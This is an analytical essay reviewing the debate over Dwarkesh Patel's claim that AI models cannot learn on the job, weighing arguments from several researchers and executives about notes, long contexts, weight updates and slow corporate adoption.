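Nobody in this debate cites a measurement of how long new employees take to become productive. Patel repeats a common remark that they aren't worth their cost for six months or more. A reader who commented on the 2025 essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast had just lost a designer and expected the replacement to need six to twelve months to become as productive. He added that people who sell to large companies often need one to two years in a new firm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that many employees are not profitable for years. He also passes on an estimate from Claude Opus, which he thought reasonable, that people spend one hour learning for every two they work, with a little less than half of that learning done on the job.

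Even better figures would mix several causes of a slow start. A new saleswoman is slow partly because she doesn't know the products, but also because customers don't trust her yet and she is waiting for access to the right systems. An AI agent would have the same trouble with trust and access however fast it learned. Some of what a beginner learns in her first year is general skill, such as how to write a contract, that a model already has. The salespeople are the most useful example because they already know how to sell, so most of their slow start must come from the new company and its customers.

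Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment under Patel's essay that learning on the job is very useful, but wrote that something else limits models on most useful tasks. His example was software engineering, where models could not match a person given three hours, typically because they were bad at working independently or got confused. A person can't learn much about an employer in three hours, so a model that fails at such tasks has a more basic problem than being unable to learn on the job.

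This example dates from June 2025, and models can now complete much longer tasks. That doesn't refute Greenblatt, but once a model is a competent agent, its ignorance of the company accounts for more of its remaining failures. The founders of Engram, a start-up, describe the situation this way in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. One of them, Jessy Lin, says that the bottleneck is no longer raw intelligence but understanding new and changing contexts. Engram sells a solution to this problem, so her opinion is not independent evidence.

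Other critics think Patel generalises from unusual work. Matt Reardon accused him of assuming that the work he is close to is harder than average to automate. Mowshowitz said that Patel does things most people can't, and that most hours of white-collar work don't give people subtle knowledge. Patel thinks everyone does a hundred things a day that need judgement and context from the job, and that these vary from day to day even for the same person. Neither side has data. A study could compare how well experienced employees and capable temporary staff do the same ordinary tasks, broken down by type of work.

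Programmers have more experience with AI agents than people in any other field. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in an interview with Patel (2026) that Claude Code's lack of familiarity with the codebase is "not high up on the list of complaints" he sees about it. Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the codebase itself serves as a memory outside the programmer's head. Amodei answered that if the model gets from reading the code what a person needs six months to learn, then the model learned it in context.

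Complaints are an imperfect guide to whether a model lacks familiarity with a codebase. Code that breaks an unwritten contract may run without an error message. A user who notices the problem weeks later will report a bug, and may never learn that a colleague would have avoided it. An agent can break such a contract even when it has all the relevant code. Patel cited METR's early trial, in which experienced developers were slower with AI, but later data suggest a speedup.

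### Whether models get better with use

A model's weights don't improve with use, but many products built on models do. A system that keeps its history can improve over a series of tasks, as several did in Continual Learning Bench. Patel describes a similar improvement when he writes an essay with a model. Its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites them it starts to make good suggestions. He complains that little of this improvement lasts and that it builds more slowly than a person's. The benchmarks of work tasks have no human scores to compare with, so his comparison rests on his impression of his editors.

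Some products also update their models' weights during use. Khurram Javed, a researcher who co-founded a company with Rich Sutton, calls Cursor's Tab and Composer examples of continual learning in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But he objects that someone who wants to teach her own version something specific doesn't "want to fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. Patel makes the same point in his 2026 essay, saying that no product yet learns different things for different users in this way. Engram describes its models as "always training", but this is the company's own claim.

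Greenblatt thinks the techniques for doing better already exist. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting a lot in response to a single case. Reinforcement learning could work the same way, with a colleague's comments or the model's own judgement as the signal. It currently works worse because models learn less from each case and are not good enough at judging their own results, especially once training pushes them to score well on that judgement. He considers both differences of degree. For Patel's transcripts and clips, he thinks ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, but nobody offers it as an easy-to-use feature.

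If he is right about the podcast, the second premise describes what companies currently sell, and a better product could make it false. Patel's later emphasis on sample efficiency brings him close to Greenblatt's diagnosis, but they still disagree about whether such a large difference in degree is a minor point or the whole problem.

### The saxophone lesson

Patel defends the third premise with an analogy. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends a student away after her first mistake and writes detailed instructions for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker from them. When he fails, the teacher improves the instructions for a third student. Patel says that no child would ever learn this way, but that users have no other way to teach a model.

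Mowshowitz doubts this argument. A teacher whose student is a model can return it to exactly the same state as often as she likes. She can also give it hundreds of thousands of words of instructions, let it look up far more, and build tools for the hard parts. With enough work, he says, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly, though the language model alone could not do it.

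The saxophone example also favors Patel's argument, because playing the saxophone is a bodily skill, the kind Polanyi thought nobody could put fully into words. A supplier's letter consists of words, so notes and examples can convey much more of the skill of writing one.

Mowshowitz calls the trouble with the essays a "Skill Issue", slang for a user not knowing how to use a tool well. Since a few rewritten paragraphs teach the model Patel's style, Mowshowitz suggests saving some of these exchanges and starting each session with them. Patel also complains that Claude Code sometimes reverses a hard-won optimisation after summarising a long session, because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz would put the reason in a code comment, where the model sees it before changing anything, but he says he doesn't know whether this works yet.

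Both proposals are sensible, but they leave the work of learning to the user, who has to notice what the model will need, write it down and keep it up to date. An editor does that herself, and Patel stresses that his editors noticed things nobody told them. In the simulated internship, the lessons agents wrote from their own mistakes helped far less than hints the researchers had written. So notes can help a good deal, and the harder part seems to be writing the right ones. Patel's conclusion that notes don't build a skill at all goes beyond this evidence.

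### Six months in a context window

The notes would matter less if the model could keep everything in its context. Amodei describes in-context learning as similar to learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term". He says a million tokens can be days of human learning. He thinks this ability, together with the broad knowledge from training, may be enough for most of what people expect from AI, and that longer contexts need engineering but no new science. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that context and stored memories can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes, but it presents its accompanying training method as an untested sketch.

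Nathan Lambert, who researches language models at the Allen Institute for AI, is more dismissive of the search for new methods. Transformer reports that he calls continual learning an "algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers. He thinks developers only need to keep scaling their systems to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". His prediction is about behaviour, and an assistant that behaved just like a colleague who had learned the date format would meet the definition of improvement from experience, wherever the lesson was stored.

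Patel's figures allow a rough estimate of what six months would take. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, and that an hour of video is about a million tokens. For the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, he gives 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in the context. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours.

| What the model keeps from six months | Tokens | Working memory |
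|---|---|---|
| All the words a person hears and reads at work | 2 to 3 million | 0.6 to 1 terabyte |
| The same hours as video | about 1 billion | about 320 terabytes |

The words would fill two or three context windows of a million tokens, or one to one and a half of the largest, which hold about two million. The working memory would be about five to seven times the size of the model's weights, which is expensive, but not absurd, to keep ready for every employee the model replaces. A video editor's six months would be far too much to hold, which may be one reason Patel and Amodei see the problem so differently. The figures would be lower with newer models, which store less per token, or with a harness that leaves out most of what an employee hears.

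Patel also doubts that a growing store is a good way to learn. He says people compress their experience, and that this helps them generalise. He mentions people who can recall tables of random numbers years later but struggle with abstractions and metaphors. In the model he used as his example, each token in context takes up about 35 million times as much memory as each training token does in the weights. This shows that training compresses far more, but not that a model reasons worse from uncompressed text. Keeping complete records of earlier attempts was among the best methods in the invented games, though it didn't help agents see through their opponents at poker.

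The model also has to be able to use a long context. One commenter under the 2025 essay agrees with the principle and regards a person's whole career as a single long session, but says the first few examples in a context help a lot and later ones hardly at all. Amodei attributes the decline in quality over long contexts to training, because a model trained on short contexts can perform worse when its developer offers it with long ones. Patel takes this as a sign that models don't carry over what they learn from short tasks to long ones, but concedes that he may be reading too much into it.

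### Ideas outside the training data

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks no context is long enough for what he calls "real" continual learning. He separates keeping track of information from building new knowledge, which means forming new concepts that later learning can build on. AlphaZero, a program that became expert at board games by playing against itself, built its knowledge through millions of changes to its weights. A 15-year-old who becomes a world expert by 35 also builds new knowledge. Byrnes says that no system of notes would let the teenager skip those twenty years, and that no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

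His argument has four steps:

1. A model with fixed weights can only do what its network is able to compute from the text in front of it.
2. A learner whose weights change over millions of steps becomes a different network, with abilities the original lacked.
3. To match it, the fixed model would have to imitate the whole learning process with the temporary values it computes as it reads.
4. The only practical way to find out where a long learning process leads is to run it, with weights that really change.

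So a language model can imitate a man as he is today, or as he would be after a month of introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics it knows from training. But it can't imitate the years-long process of building a field that appears nowhere in its training text. Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which someone puts a huge textbook on a wholly unfamiliar science into a model's context. He is sure that the model could not understand the book, criticise it and build on it, but he reports no experiment to support this opinion.

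He allows that models may imitate a small number of learning steps in context, such as what a group of geniuses could do in one minute. But he doesn't think context alone could produce the new sciences and schools of philosophy that the same group would develop if locked away for a hundred years.

What a new employee has to learn falls somewhere between what takes a minute and what takes a century. In the poisoning game, agents with fixed weights worked out the king's taste, which was in no training text but combined familiar features such as spicy and soft. Much of what a buyer learns in her first year is probably also new information made of familiar parts, such as which supplier delivers late, who signs off on large orders, and how the company writes its dates. A fixed model with good records could learn all this even if Byrnes is entirely right about new sciences. His argument bears more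 on research, and on people who spend decades becoming good at something few others do.

A reader asked Byrnes whether an agent that permanently stores new facts in a database counts as learning continually. Byrnes didn't mind the label, but said it was not what he meant. Another reader suggested letting a model learn something in context and then training it on the result. Byrnes replied that the learning would then come from the training, so his argument would not apply to such a system. Patel hopes self-distillation will do roughly what this second reader suggested.

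### Learning from one's own experience

Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects fixed weights for a different reason. He and Javed start from the big world hypothesis, that the world is massively more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains many other minds. Any agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep adjusting. Sutton finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from something that has stopped learning.

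He also doesn't think developers can prepare a model for everything with artificial training data, because a program that generates such data can only describe a small world. For example, he says that what matters to him during a conversation is what the other person is thinking, which no simulation can supply. A simulation also can't supply what an assistant has to learn about what one customer wants.

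The hypothesis is a good reason to keep learning, but it doesn't show that the learning must happen in the weights, since what a customer wants can also go into a note. The interviewer, Sonya Huang of Sequoia, suggested keeping common skills in the weights and personal details in the context. Javed agreed that some of it could stay in the context but said the weights must be able to change too. He described people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their own limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

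The example is about replacing an old foundation, which is where notes are weakest, because a new note has to override the habits already in the model's weights. Coding agents often broke their user's rules even when all the rules were in the context. Changing the weights might remove the old habit, so that notes would not have to counteract it in every session.

Developers can't do this now because of catastrophic forgetting. Javed says Cursor avoids it by learning from many users at once. Sutton thinks the forgetting can be cured by giving each weight its own learning speed, so that a new example barely changes most of them, and by continually adding units with random weights, from which new abilities can develop. According to Javed, these methods can't be added to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn during its initial training. Their company, Oak Lab, aims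 to build such systems but has not yet shown one on the scale of current language models.

### A high starting level

Patel's fourth premise holds only between model releases. In June 2025 he rated models five out of ten at his podcast tasks, and in February 2026 he told Amodei that they did perhaps a seven out of ten job at picking clips. The ratings are informal and cover slightly different work, but any improvement came from new models rather than his feedback, and he still hired people. In the invented example above, the model's 70 points would rise with every release, while the employee's lead would depend on what she alone knows about the company.

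Amodei relies on this rise. Models already know more than he does about baseball, electronics and the samurai, and he thinks such breadth alone may make them better at everything. He expects existing methods to be enough to earn AI companies trillions of dollars, even if no model ever learns on the job. Mowshowitz argues that if models don't fit a job designed for a person, companies would reorganise their work around what the models do well rather than give up. For example, a model could draft every letter and one experienced buyer could check the drafts.

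Patel replies by pointing to what companies do now. He calls it "cope" to say that AI is already capable enough and firms are just slow to adopt it. A model can read a company's entire message archive in minutes, and the company can copy a proven model as often as it likes. Hiring a person is slower and riskier, yet companies pay people more than $50 trillion a year. Patel also quotes Byrnes's point that experienced, enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy immediately.

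Amodei agrees that models are not yet equal to people in general, but insists that slow adoption is real. A large company has to put a new tool through legal and security checks, and managers have to explain it to their staff. His evidence is that individual developers and start-ups adopt the same product many months before large firms do. This is a good comparison because the model is the same and only the customer differs.

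Patel's podcast is a useful test case for the same reason. It has no procurement department, and Patel spent a hundred hours trying to make the tools work, so slow adoption can't explain why he still employs people. But he judges the results by his own taste, which makes learning unusually important, so his case is weak evidence about an insurance company that processes a million similar claims.

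### Objections to the observation and to its importance

Some critics argue that deployed models do learn, or could with what is already available. Others do not dispute the lack of learning but deny that it matters much.

| Objection | What it disputes |
|---|---|
| Systems with stored notes or records improve over a series of tasks | The observation, because the system does get better |
| Good examples and comments would fix Patel's problems | The observation, because he has not used the tools fully |
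| Companies could train models on one customer's feedback | The observation, but only for products that don't yet exist as a standard feature |
| Months of work could fit in the context | The need to change weights, which is Patel's later claim |
| Most tasks fail for other reasons | The importance |
| Developers can train for common tasks in advance | The importance |
| Companies are slow to adopt new tools | The importance, because it offers another reason why firms use AI less than they could |

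Hardly anyone disputes the observation outright. Mowshowitz calls Patel "remarkably obsessed" with continual learning in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), but writes that it is not solved. Amodei says Anthropic is working on continual learning. Greenblatt thinks most tasks fail for other reasons, but he also doubts that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

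Patel's claim that models learn less from use than people do is therefore better supported than his claim that this is the main thing holding them back. An insurance company could save a great deal of money with a model that never learns anything about the company, even though a user who writes to the same supplier every week would still have to correct the date each time.
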